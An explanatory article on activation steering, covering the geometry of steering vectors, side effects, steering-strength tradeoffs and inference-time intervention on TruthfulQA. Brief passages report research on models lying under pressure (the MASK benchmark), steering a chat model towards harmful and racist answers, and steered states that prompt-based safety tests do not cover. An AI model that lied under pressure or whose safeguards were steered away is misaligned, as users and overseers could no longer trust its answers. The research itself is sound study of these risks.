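# Truthfulness steering and fine-grained concept steering as tests of safe representation editing

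## How a model's internal representations are steered

Activation steering changes a large language model's output by altering the numbers the model computes internally as it runs, without retraining it. Truthfulness steering aims to make answers truer or more honest. Fine-grained concept steering aims to add or remove one specific idea, such as a landmark or a gender bias.

The technique is part of the wider field of representation engineering. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 130 papers and found that researchers most often steer truthfulness, harmfulness and toxicity. For truthfulness, they counted 17 successful experiments and one failure, but they advise caution about this ratio because failed attempts are less likely to be published.

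Steering appeals to people working on AI safety because, if honesty exists inside a model as a quantity that engineers can find, they could increase it directly instead of relying on training to produce it. But the same edit may also disturb behaviour they didn't mean to change, so evidence that it has the intended effect isn't enough to show that it is safe.

### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer does the same sort of computation with its own trained weights. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one token is called an activation. An activation usually has thousands of entries and is a point in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers speak of activation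 space and of directions in it.

Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the residual stream at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier components have written, setting aside some rescaling steps. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Steering relies on the running sum in the residual stream, because a vector that an engineer adds at layer 15 stays in the sum for all later layers to read, unless one of them writes something that cancels it.

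Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head as reading the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens, combining information from them with more weight on some positions than others, and writing the result into the current token's stream. The layer's other part, the multi-layer perceptron, processes each token's vector separately. Most steering methods change the residual stream, but some, such as inference-time intervention, change the output of a few selected attention heads.

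### Concepts as directions

Steering rests on an assumption about how models store what they compute. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the distance an activation extends along that direction gives the concept's intensity. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple formal version: every concept has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present,

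h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If this were exactly right, adding a concept's vector to an activation would be the same as adding the concept. The classic example is from word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly equal to the vector from "man" to "woman".

The linear representation hypothesis does not hold exactly in every case. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all of a network's features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have already weakened the case for the strong version, since several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Counterexamples cannot refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those that are directions.

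Their remedy is to tie every claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of test data. A small model that researchers trained on moves from the board game Othello shows why this is needed. Probes (simple classifiers that read a property off activations) distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers redefined the feature as "my piece" against "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%. The model had a linear representation of the board, but not in the terms the researchers first tried. Anyone steering a model for "truth" is likewise assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the word matches something the network computes.

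### Adding a vector or taking a component away

The basic operation is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, and v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space that the engineer adds to change behaviour. The steering strength, α (alpha), is the multiplier that sets how far the activation moves. A negative α moves it in the opposite direction. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, write the same equation with labels for the layer and the token position, since the engineer has to choose both, and each choice affects the result. Wehner and colleagues report that steering at every generated token controls behaviour better than steering once, but also reduces output quality more.

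The alternative is ablation, which removes from an activation its component along v:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

The dot product h · v measures how far h extends along v, and the ablation formula subtracts that component from h. The size of the change therefore depends on how far the activation already extends along v, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount.

The most common way to compute v is to take the difference in means. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first tracking truthfulness and the second formality. An engineer records the activations for two true statements, (3, 1) and (5, 3), and for two false ones, (0, 1) and (2, 1). The true pair averages (4, 2) and the false pair averages (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (3, 1).

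| Operation on a new activation h = (0, 2) | Result |
|---|---|
| Add v with α = 0.5 | (1.5, 2.5) |
| Add v with α = 1 | (3, 3) |
| Add v with α = −1 | (−3, 1) |
| Ablate v | (−0.6, 1.8) |

The true statements in this toy set happened to be more formal, so v has a formality component, and adding it makes every answer a little more formal as well as more truthful. An engineer would not notice this by inspecting real activations, because their coordinates are not labelled. Adding v can also cause problems when the input needs no correction. For example, adding v to (4, 2), the average true statement, gives (7, 3), well beyond anything in the examples. Wehner and colleagues cite work by Im and Li, which found that difference-in-means vectors work well on negative examples but greatly reduce performance on examples that were already positive.

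*Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) describes an experiment by Lucchetti and Guha on models that complete computer code. They collected pairs of code snippets with the same meaning, where the model predicted a variable's type correctly for one snippet but failed on the other after a harmless change such as a new variable name. For each layer, they computed a vector by subtracting the failed snippet's residual stream at the last token from the successful snippet's. They then added these vectors to the last token's residual stream when the model processed new code. This corrected many wrong predictions, and vectors made from Python code also worked on TypeScript.

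The recipe also has some theoretical support. Singh and colleagues, whose proof Loftus and colleagues summarise, showed that adding the difference in means between two groups of activations is the smallest change, among linear maps plus a shift, that makes one group's average match the other's. The result covers only averages, so other traces of the original concept can remain in the activations.

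Fine-tuning and weight editing both change a model's parameters. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples or rewards, while weight editing makes targeted changes, often to a single fact. The steering described here modifies activations as the model produces them, without changing the parameters, so an operator can switch it off or adjust its strength between requests.

### Directions from probes and sparse autoencoders

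A trained probe also provides a direction for steering. The usual probe computes a score, w · h + b, and predicts "true" when the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w to separate the scores of true and false examples as well as possible. The score rises fastest in the direction of w, so an engineer can use w as a steering vector, though w doesn't determine how far to move. This direction can differ from the difference in means, because the direction that best separates two clouds of points is not always the line between their centres. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of calculating a direction from contrasting examples. Difference in means did best in six of them, and probe weights usually came next.

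Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a concept in advance. The SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features from a very large number of activations, and reconstructs each activation from the few features that are active in it. The dictionary needs more features than the activation has dimensions because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Each feature has its own direction, and a person or another language model gives it a short label after looking at the texts that activate it most. To steer the model, an engineer picks a feature by its label and raises or lowers its activation, as Anthropic did with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

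A feature's label can be misleading. Wehner and colleagues cite a finding by Durmus and colleagues that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict what happens when someone turns it up. The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept an engineer wants, such as honesty.

### Truthfulness, honesty and faithfulness

Papers on steering often use these words interchangeably. *Truthful AI* (2021) separated the first two for AI systems, and *Representation Engineering* (2023) applied the distinction to steering.

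A model is truthful when what it says is true. One that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is untruthful, regardless of its internal state.

A model is honest when what it says matches what it internally represents as true. If it represents Sydney as Australia's capital, "Sydney" is an honest answer, and "Canberra", produced only to agree with the user, would be truthful but dishonest.

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the text the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019; a summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine is unfaithful. If the article were wrong, a faithful summary would repeat the error. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) points out that some authors instead use "faithfulness" to mean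 whether a model's written-out reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer.

Honesty is the hardest of these to measure, because it requires some account of what a model "believes". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief, for practical purposes, as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, with no pressure to say anything else. The benchmark then applies pressure, for instance by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood, and counts a lie when the statement contradicts the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy of belief rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A high score on a truthfulness test may therefore reflect only knowledge. A steering vector might bring out a fact that the model encodes but fails to state, though it is hard to see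 how one fixed direction could supply thousands of facts the model lacks.

### What makes a concept fine-grained

"Fine-grained" has no settled technical definition, but a distinction drawn by Wehner and colleagues helps clarify it. They separate behavioural characteristics such as honesty or harmfulness, which are abstract and depend on context, from concepts that concern the content of the output, such as "talking about weddings" or "social security numbers". A fine-grained concept is narrow enough for a reader to check whether a text contains it. It also has closely related concepts that a precise edit should leave unchanged. For example, strengthening a model's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge should not also strengthen its representation of bridges or San Francisco in general.

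Even a narrow label can cover different things. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which meant the step from "king" to "queen" in one experiment and stereotyped continuations of sentences about nurses in another, so success with one is no evidence about the other.

### Why steering serves as a test

A probe with high accuracy shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation, which probes can support, from representation use, which needs an intervention. Researchers change the representation while keeping the input fixed, then check whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

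Steering intervenes on a model's internal representations. Evaluating any steering result requires asking whether the target changed, whether it changed for the claimed reason, and what else changed.

Efficacy is how far an intervention changes the property it targets. For a fine-grained concept, a keyword search may be enough to measure it. For honesty or style, researchers mostly rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. These judges make mistakes, and when Ren and colleagues checked their judging process against human labels on 150 examples, the two agreed 86.4% of the time.

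Much steering research is weakest at explaining why a vector works. An engineer may build an honesty vector by contrasting prompts that tell a model to be honest with prompts that tell it to lie. Wehner and colleagues observe that the resulting vector might capture "the human wants me to be honest" instead of honesty itself. A vector that works is also not necessarily the model's own representation of the concept, since many vectors may work. Wehner and colleagues cite a search that found 800 mutually perpendicular directions, each of which got a model to write code.

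One useful way to check whether a steering effect depends on the chosen direction is to try other directions of the same length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) did this with vectors that induce a model to carry out a particular task. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, against at most 0.085 for four comparison directions. In a Qwen model, the intended vector reached 0.544, but three vectors that should have been irrelevant scored between 0.612 and 0.665. If the researchers had tested only the intended vector, steering would have appeared to work in both models, but the choice of direction mattered much only in Llama. Even for Llama, the paper does not conclude that steering recreates the state the model would have reached by itself.

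An intervention's specificity is the degree to which it leaves everything else unchanged. Goyal and Daumé use the example of a model that refuses too much. A vector might get the model to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, but it is specific only if the model still refuses to explain how to make a bomb. A side effect is any change in a property other than the one steered, and papers also call it an off-target effect, entanglement or a cross-effect.

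Researchers look for side effects by rerunning standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, by having a judge rate fluency, or by calculating the KL divergence, a measure of how far steering has moved the model's next-token probabilities. If two tokens were equally likely before steering and have probabilities of 90% and 10% afterwards, the divergence of the new probabilities from the old is about 0.37. If nothing changed, it is zero. Intended and unintended changes can both raise the divergence, so it cannot replace tests of particular behaviours. Those tests are often missing, and only 35% of the papers that Wehner and colleagues surveyed report how steering affected the model's general capabilities.

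## What theory predicts when one direction is moved

Some of a steering vector's side effects follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose a later part of the model reads a second property, such as formality, by taking the dot product of the activation h with a direction u. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the reading becomes

u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

If u and v both have length 1, u · v is the cosine of the angle between them, c, and the reading changes by αc. For example, if c is 0.3, a shift of 4 along a truthfulness direction changes the formality reading by 1.2. Whether this matters depends on how much the formality reading normally varies. This change would be hard to notice if ordinary texts differ by 20 units, but not if they differ by 2.

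Ablation has the same problem, since removing a component of size s along v changes the formality reading by −sc. An engineer who knows u can steer with v − cu instead, which leaves formality unchanged and still moves truthfulness by 4 × (1 − 0.09) = 3.64. But this protects only properties whose directions are already known.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. Under superposition, a model stores more than n features, so some of their directions must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four,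 as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

When five features form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81, so activating one feature changes the reading of every other. The network can tolerate this because two features are rarely active together, and because it replaces negative values with zero, which filters out some of the interference. Steering at every token keeps one feature active all the time, so it may make interference too frequent for the network to tolerate. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

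Larger spaces are much less crowded, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that a model can still store exponentially many features even if the next layer has to read every one linearly.

In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√4,096 = 1/64. A shift of 10 along one direction therefore changes the reading along an unrelated one by about 0.16. If the model has 10,000 other readings, their squared changes add up to 10,000 × (10/64)² ≈ 244, compared with 10² = 100 for the target.

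This total overstates the change because it counts the activation's 10-unit movement about 2.4 times across 10,000 readings in 4,096 dimensions. A later neuron that responds only to readings above 0.5 gives the same output whether its reading is 0 or 0.16. The interference matters when readings are already close to a threshold, since a reading of 0.4 would rise to 0.56 and trigger the neuron. If many features are active at once, more readings are likely to be close to a threshold.

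The directions for related concepts probably overlap more than random directions do. When one direction is moved by 10 units, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.3 moves by 3 units and adds 9 to the sum of squared changes, as much as about 370 unrelated readings combined. After strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge concept, it therefore makes sense to check for damage to other bridges and San Francisco before checking arithmetic.

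### Linear gains and quadratic losses

The overlap calculation predicts how a reading inside the model moves. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived how the model's answers should change. They score alignment as the probability of answers that show the wanted behaviour minus the probability of answers that don't, so the score ranges from −1 to +1. They define helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to a general question.

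Their result depends on several assumptions. Steering must change the final layer by an amount proportional to α, which they expect only for small α. This change must favour every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin. On questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, it must shift the scores of the likeliest answers at random, without favouring right or wrong ones.

Under these assumptions, the alignment score is at least

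tanh(kα + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the score without steering and k increases with the margin. The tanh curve is S-shaped, so the guaranteed gain is roughly linear in the middle and levels off near +1. A model that almost always misbehaves starts on the flat lower part of the curve, where weak steering achieves little.

The quadratic loss comes from softmax, which turns token scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose steering raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.2 and lowers the score of another, equally likely one by 0.2. This multiplies their exponentials by 1.221 and 0.819, which average 1.020, so together the wrong answers gain 2%. Doubling the steering strength changes the scores by 0.4, which raises the average to 1.081 and the gain to 8%, so the loss roughly quadruples.

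If both rules held exactly, with a gain of aα and a loss of bα² on the same scale, the net benefit would be aα − bα². Its slope, a − 2bα, is zero at

α = a / (2b)

If steering at strength α produces a gain of aα and a loss of bα², the net benefit is greatest at α = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that strength. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.02, the best strength is 5, where the gain is 1 and the loss is 0.5. The loss at the best strength is always half the gain, which may be too much for a safety measure. An engineer could instead choose the largest acceptable loss, L, and set α = √(L/b). Accepting a loss of 0.02 gives a strength of 1 and a gain of 0.2.

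Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on helpfulness, so it guarantees a minimum loss but doesn't limit how large the loss can be. It therefore doesn't establish that weak steering is harmless. The bound is also loose. With values typical of their paper, it falls below the model's original helpfulness only when the steering strength exceeds about 3.

The case for mild steering therefore depends on Wolf and colleagues' experiments. They steered Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and steered the chat version towards such answers. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the alignment score, while the probability of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell only modestly. The theory predicted the shapes of the curves correctly, but their steepness less accurately. Wolf and colleagues estimated a growth rate of 0.1 to 0.4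 from the model's internal changes, but fitting the alignment curve gave a rate between 0.5 and 3.

The assumption of random effects is doubtful for truthfulness steering, because factual questions are related to truthfulness. If a vector systematically makes some wrong answers more likely, perhaps because they sound cautious, the loss will also have a linear part. The same applies in fine-grained concept steering to concepts closely related to the target.

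*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a quadratic loss in a different way. It analyses a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. The paper measures damage by cross-entropy, which rises when a model gives lower probability to the tokens that actually come next in a text. A perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, so a small step in any direction raises cross-entropy by an amount proportional to α². In eleven real models, cross-entropy followed this U-shape around zero but levelled off at high strengths. A quadratic curve fitted to weak steering will therefore overestimate the damage from very strong steering.

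They also found that as α increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, so at some strengths the concept is prominent but the output has not yet collapsed onto a few words. Where the peaks fall depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

### Perpendicular directions can interact later

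A steering vector that doesn't overlap with another property's direction at the layer where it is added can still change that property in later layers. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular coordinates, x for truthfulness and y for formality, and a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, x + y − 3) and adds the result to formality. For the activation (0, 2), the neuron outputs 0. If steering raises truthfulness by 4, the activation becomes (4, 2), the neuron outputs 3, and formality rises from 2 to 5. But for (0, −2), the same shift gives (4, −2), the neuron still outputs 0, and formality stays at −2. Because the side effect depends on the input, the cosine between the two directions at the steered layer can't predict it.

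Rescaling also causes interactions between directions, because models bring the residual stream to a standard size before each layer's computations. If an activation has length 10 and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, the new length is 14.1. After rescaling, every component of the original activation is 29% smaller than it would have been without steering.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering strength α grows without limit, the steering vector dominates the residual stream and the next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt. This explains the plateau in cross-entropy. With a vector for lying at a strength of 200, the most likely tokens included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". Most of these words are associated with lying, but producing them is not the same as telling lies.

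### Why the choice of inner product matters

The dot product is one example of an inner product, a rule for calculating lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training doesn't determine which inner product is right. A model scores each token by the dot product of the final-layer activation with that token's output vector. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, and different sets of activations and output vectors can produce the same probabilities.

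For example, the output directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we double the first coordinate of every output vector and halve the first coordinate of every activation, every score stays the same, so the model behaves identically. But the two directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

The overlap u · v stays the same under this change as long as u is the direction the model uses to read the property, because the changes in the two vectors then cancel. The cosine between two *steering* vectors can change, so an engineer who finds that an honesty vector and a politeness vector are perpendicular can't conclude from this alone that they will not interfere.

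*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. A concept that a probe can read stays readable after any reversible linear change of coordinates, but perpendicular directions generally stay perpendicular only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

Park, Choe and Veitch propose choosing the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender qualify because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They estimate one as

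⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors across the whole vocabulary. The estimate assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the readings of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. The corresponding steering vector is Cov(γ)⁻¹ multiplied by the concept's direction among the output vectors.

If these conditions hold, adding the male-to-female vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". Park, Choe and Veitch found this pattern in Llama 2 7B. With the prompt "Long live the", adding the vector at a strength of 0.2 moved "queen" from fourth place to first.

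Near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence of independent concepts than they may seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality found in this line of research appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. One reason to expect this is that random directions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/64.

The approach also defines a concept through pairs of single tokens, such as "king" and "queen", which suits some concepts better than others. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no such pairs. For example, "Canberra" is a true answer to one question and a false answer to another. The theory also covers only the final layer, whereas engineers usually steer earlier ones.

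Steering can change two tokens' probabilities even when the odds between them stay the same. Suppose the next word after "He is my" is "father" with probability 60%, "mother" with 20% and "friend" with 20%. If steering cuts the weight of "father" to a third and leaves the other two unchanged, all three words end up at 33%. "Friend" has gained 13 percentage points, although its score and its odds against "mother" haven't changed.

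Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this effect leakage and propose dual steering to reduce it. Dual steering moves the probability-weighted average of the tokens' output vectors in a probe's direction, then finds the activation that produces the new average, rather than adding the direction to the activation itself. They prove that this reaches a chosen probe score with the least possible change to off-target probabilities. The proof assumes that the probe captures the concept exactly and that the probabilities separate cleanly into the concept and everything else.

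In tests on Gemma 3 4B and an image-text model, dual steering preserved off-target probabilities better than adding the probe vector did. Adding a difference in means of activations often kept total probability from leaking, but it could change the ranking of off-target tokens. The experiments and the proof cover only the final layer.

### Leaving the region of normal activations

Ordinary text may produce activations in only a small part of activation space. Researchers often describe this region as a manifold, a surface that can curve. Where it curves, adding a steering vector moves the activation in a straight line off the surface.

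Researchers have found that several models represent the days of the week in a circle. On a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of a turn apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre and matches no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along straight paths with steering along a fitted curve, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the curve changed the answers smoothly from one day to the next, while straight paths took the output probabilities far from any normal pattern. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) measures such departures with "naturalness energy", which adds up how far the outputs are from plausible ones over the whole path.

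Curvature can also cause steering to change a property it was not meant to change. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model represents a bell-shaped distribution of numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Steering with a difference-in-means vector raised the mean to 500, as intended, but also made the distribution much wider. Steering along the curve instead kept the width close to its original value. A better estimate of the same straight vector would not fix this problem.

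The loss of capability when activations leave the manifold is harder to derive. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that the remaining layers process activations less reliably the further steering moves them from the manifold, and represents this with a "validity decay" factor. The paper does not commit to a particular shape for the manifold.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering does. Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a computer could list them one by one, and their activations are separate points in a continuous space. A steering vector almost never moves one of these points onto another. The proof covers random vectors and differences in means. An engineer could choose a vector that makes the activations match at one token, but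 they would differ again at the next.

An exact match is a strict requirement. In principle, even a vector a billionth as long would produce activations that no prompt can match exactly, and nobody would expect it to cause harm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that steered activations are abnormal in any way that matters. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three open-weight models, and the closest candidates were still far from the steered activations.

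The result affects how to interpret safety tests. If steering makes a model give harmful instructions, a user still might not be able to get them by typing a prompt. Even if a model passes tests with many prompts, those tests don't cover the states that steering creates, so the steered model needs its own tests.

### Which predictions experiments can test

Theory predicts the shape of many effects but not their size, because the cosines and the constants a and b differ between models and vectors. Even so, several predictions are specific enough for experiments to disprove.

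| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap determines side effects | Steer one property and compare the change in another reading with αc | The changes bear no relation to c, or A moves B much more than B moves A when each property uses one unit vector for both reading and steering |
| Superposition causes general interference | Steer with random vectors of the same length | Random vectors do no damage where the intended vector does |
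| Losses on unrelated tasks are quadratic at low strength | Halve the strength | The loss falls by half instead of three-quarters |
| Later layers create new side effects | Measure another property just after the edit and again several layers later | The change is the same at both points for every prompt |
| Straight paths leave curved regions | Steer gradually from one weekday to another | The days in between appear in order on the straight path |

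The quadratic prediction is hard to check at the low strengths where it should hold best. With b = 0.02 and a strength of 0.5, the expected loss is half a percentage point. A test with 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 1.4 points at 75% accuracy. Using the same questions before and after steering reduces this error. Even so, when a paper reports no measurable loss from mild steering, its test may have had too few questions to detect one.

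## Truthfulness steering on TruthfulQA

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) described one of the first attempts to make a language model more truthful by steering it. Their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), is still a common point of comparison. They tested it on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-following models that other groups had fine-tuned from LLaMA. ITI raised Alpaca's score on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. These models are now outdated, and the results don't show how a much larger model would respond. But researchers still use the benchmark, and many still compute their steering vectors from its answers, as Li and colleagues did.

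### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Language models learn to predict human text, so a model that does this well can be more likely to answer that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods. The larger models they tested were generally less truthful. When they changed one to three words of each question to make it ordinary trivia, the larger models did better, so the misconceptions, rather than the phrasing, probably caused most of the errors.

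TruthfulQA's questions were also chosen to be hard for one model, the largest version of GPT-3. The benchmark's creators tested their drafts on that model, dropped those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. Because TruthfulQA targets a weakness, a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model misleads its users 40% of the time.

In the main version of the test, the generation track, the model writes an answer and a grader scores it for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be 100% truthful. A true statement unrelated to the question also counts as truthful. The informativeness score is meant to identify such answers by measuring whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best GPT-3 set-up gave truthful answers 58%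 of the time, but answers that were both truthful and informative only 21% of the time. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%.

Lin and colleagues used human graders for their main results, but they also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 22,000 labelled answers to serve as an automatic judge. Its truth labels matched human labels 90–96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training data. A similar judge for informativeness reached 86.3% on one such family of models. Li and colleagues used such judges too. They also had people grade LLaMA's answers without knowing which were steered, and found that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, with no bias towards the steered or unsteered model.

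In the multiple-choice track, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each reference answer separately, without having the model write an answer. In the MC1 variant, the model scores a point if the single correct answer is more probable than every incorrect one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) counts 4,114 options for the 817 questions, about five each, so guessing would score roughly 20%.

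Some of the reference answers are wrong or disputable. An outside researcher who checked 100 questions disagreed with the reference answers on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect that the researcher was mistaken on some. A difference of two or three points between methods that both score above 90% therefore means little.

### How ITI finds and applies its directions

Li and colleagues first looked for places inside LLaMA where activations differ between true and false answers. They turned the benchmark into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false, ran every pair through the model, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), they trained a probe on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

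For many heads, the probe did no better than chance. The best probe, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time. Li and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 50%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* counts 2,585 true answers and 3,297 false ones in the benchmark, so a probe that always predicted "false" would be right 56% of the time.

This probing result motivated ITI. LLaMA's probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than its accuracy when writing answers, and Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the model has information about what is true that its answers don't reflect. But the comparison favours the probe, which only has to classify a finished answer as true or false and was trained on TruthfulQA's own labels, while the model has to write an answer without training on those labels.

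The next step was to rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the top K. For each of these heads, Li and colleagues needed a direction, θ, and they got the best results from the difference in means between true and false answers. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. As the model wrote each token of its answer, they changed the head's output x to

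x′ = x + ασθ

This is the usual steering formula, except that α is measured in standard deviations. If a head's activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 along θ, then α = 15 moves its output by 3. The other heads are unchanged.

Because the shift is the same for every token, an engineer can also add it permanently to the model's bias terms, which are constants that each layer already adds. Li and colleagues released a copy of Llama 2 edited this way. The edited model needs no extra computation to run, but an operator can no longer turn the steering down between requests.

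They had no theory for choosing the best K and α, so they tried a range of values. As the strength increased, the score rose and then fell, as expected if the gain grows roughly linearly and the loss grows faster. They settled on K = 48 and α = 15 after tuning on 81 of the benchmark's questions, and most of the later tests included those same questions.

If a head's activations were normally distributed, ordinary text would almost never shift them by 15 standard deviations. ITI can use such a large shift because it changes fewer than 5% of the heads, and each head contributes only part of what its layer adds to the residual stream.

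### How much of the gain is truth

Alpaca's 65.1% is the share of its answers judged true multiplied by the share judged informative, a product Li and colleagues call true\*informative. Their tables give this product and the truth score, so dividing the product by the truth score gives the share judged informative.

| Model and method | True\*informative (%) | True (%) | Implied informativeness (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
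|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned on TruthfulQA | 36.1 | 47.1 | 77 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA, example answers in prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 25.9 |
| LLaMA, example answers and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 98 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 93 | 33.3 |
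| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 84 | 38.9 |

In the LLaMA rows, each method learned from only 5% of the questions. For Alpaca and Vicuna, Li and colleagues computed the directions from half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

The trade-off is clearest in Vicuna, whose truth score rose by 33 points, from 55.6% to 88.6%, while its informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. Uninformative answers grew from 7.4% to 16.5% of the total. If they all count as true, as "no comment" does, they account for about 9 of the 33 points. The other 24 points, most of the gain, came from answers that were both true and informative. By the same calculation, uninformative answers account for 8 of LLaMA's 17.5 points, or nearly half its gain. Alpaca lost almost no informativeness.

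Li and colleagues measured the trade-off by counting how often LLaMA replied "I have no comment", and found that the count rose with the steering strength α. The prompt already instructs the model to give this reply unless it is completely certain, and includes it as the answer to a sample question about the square root of a banana. Steering may therefore have made the model more likely to follow an instruction already in the prompt. Li and colleagues leave the choice of α to the user, with a higher value for people who are very worried about false answers and a lower one for people who also want help.

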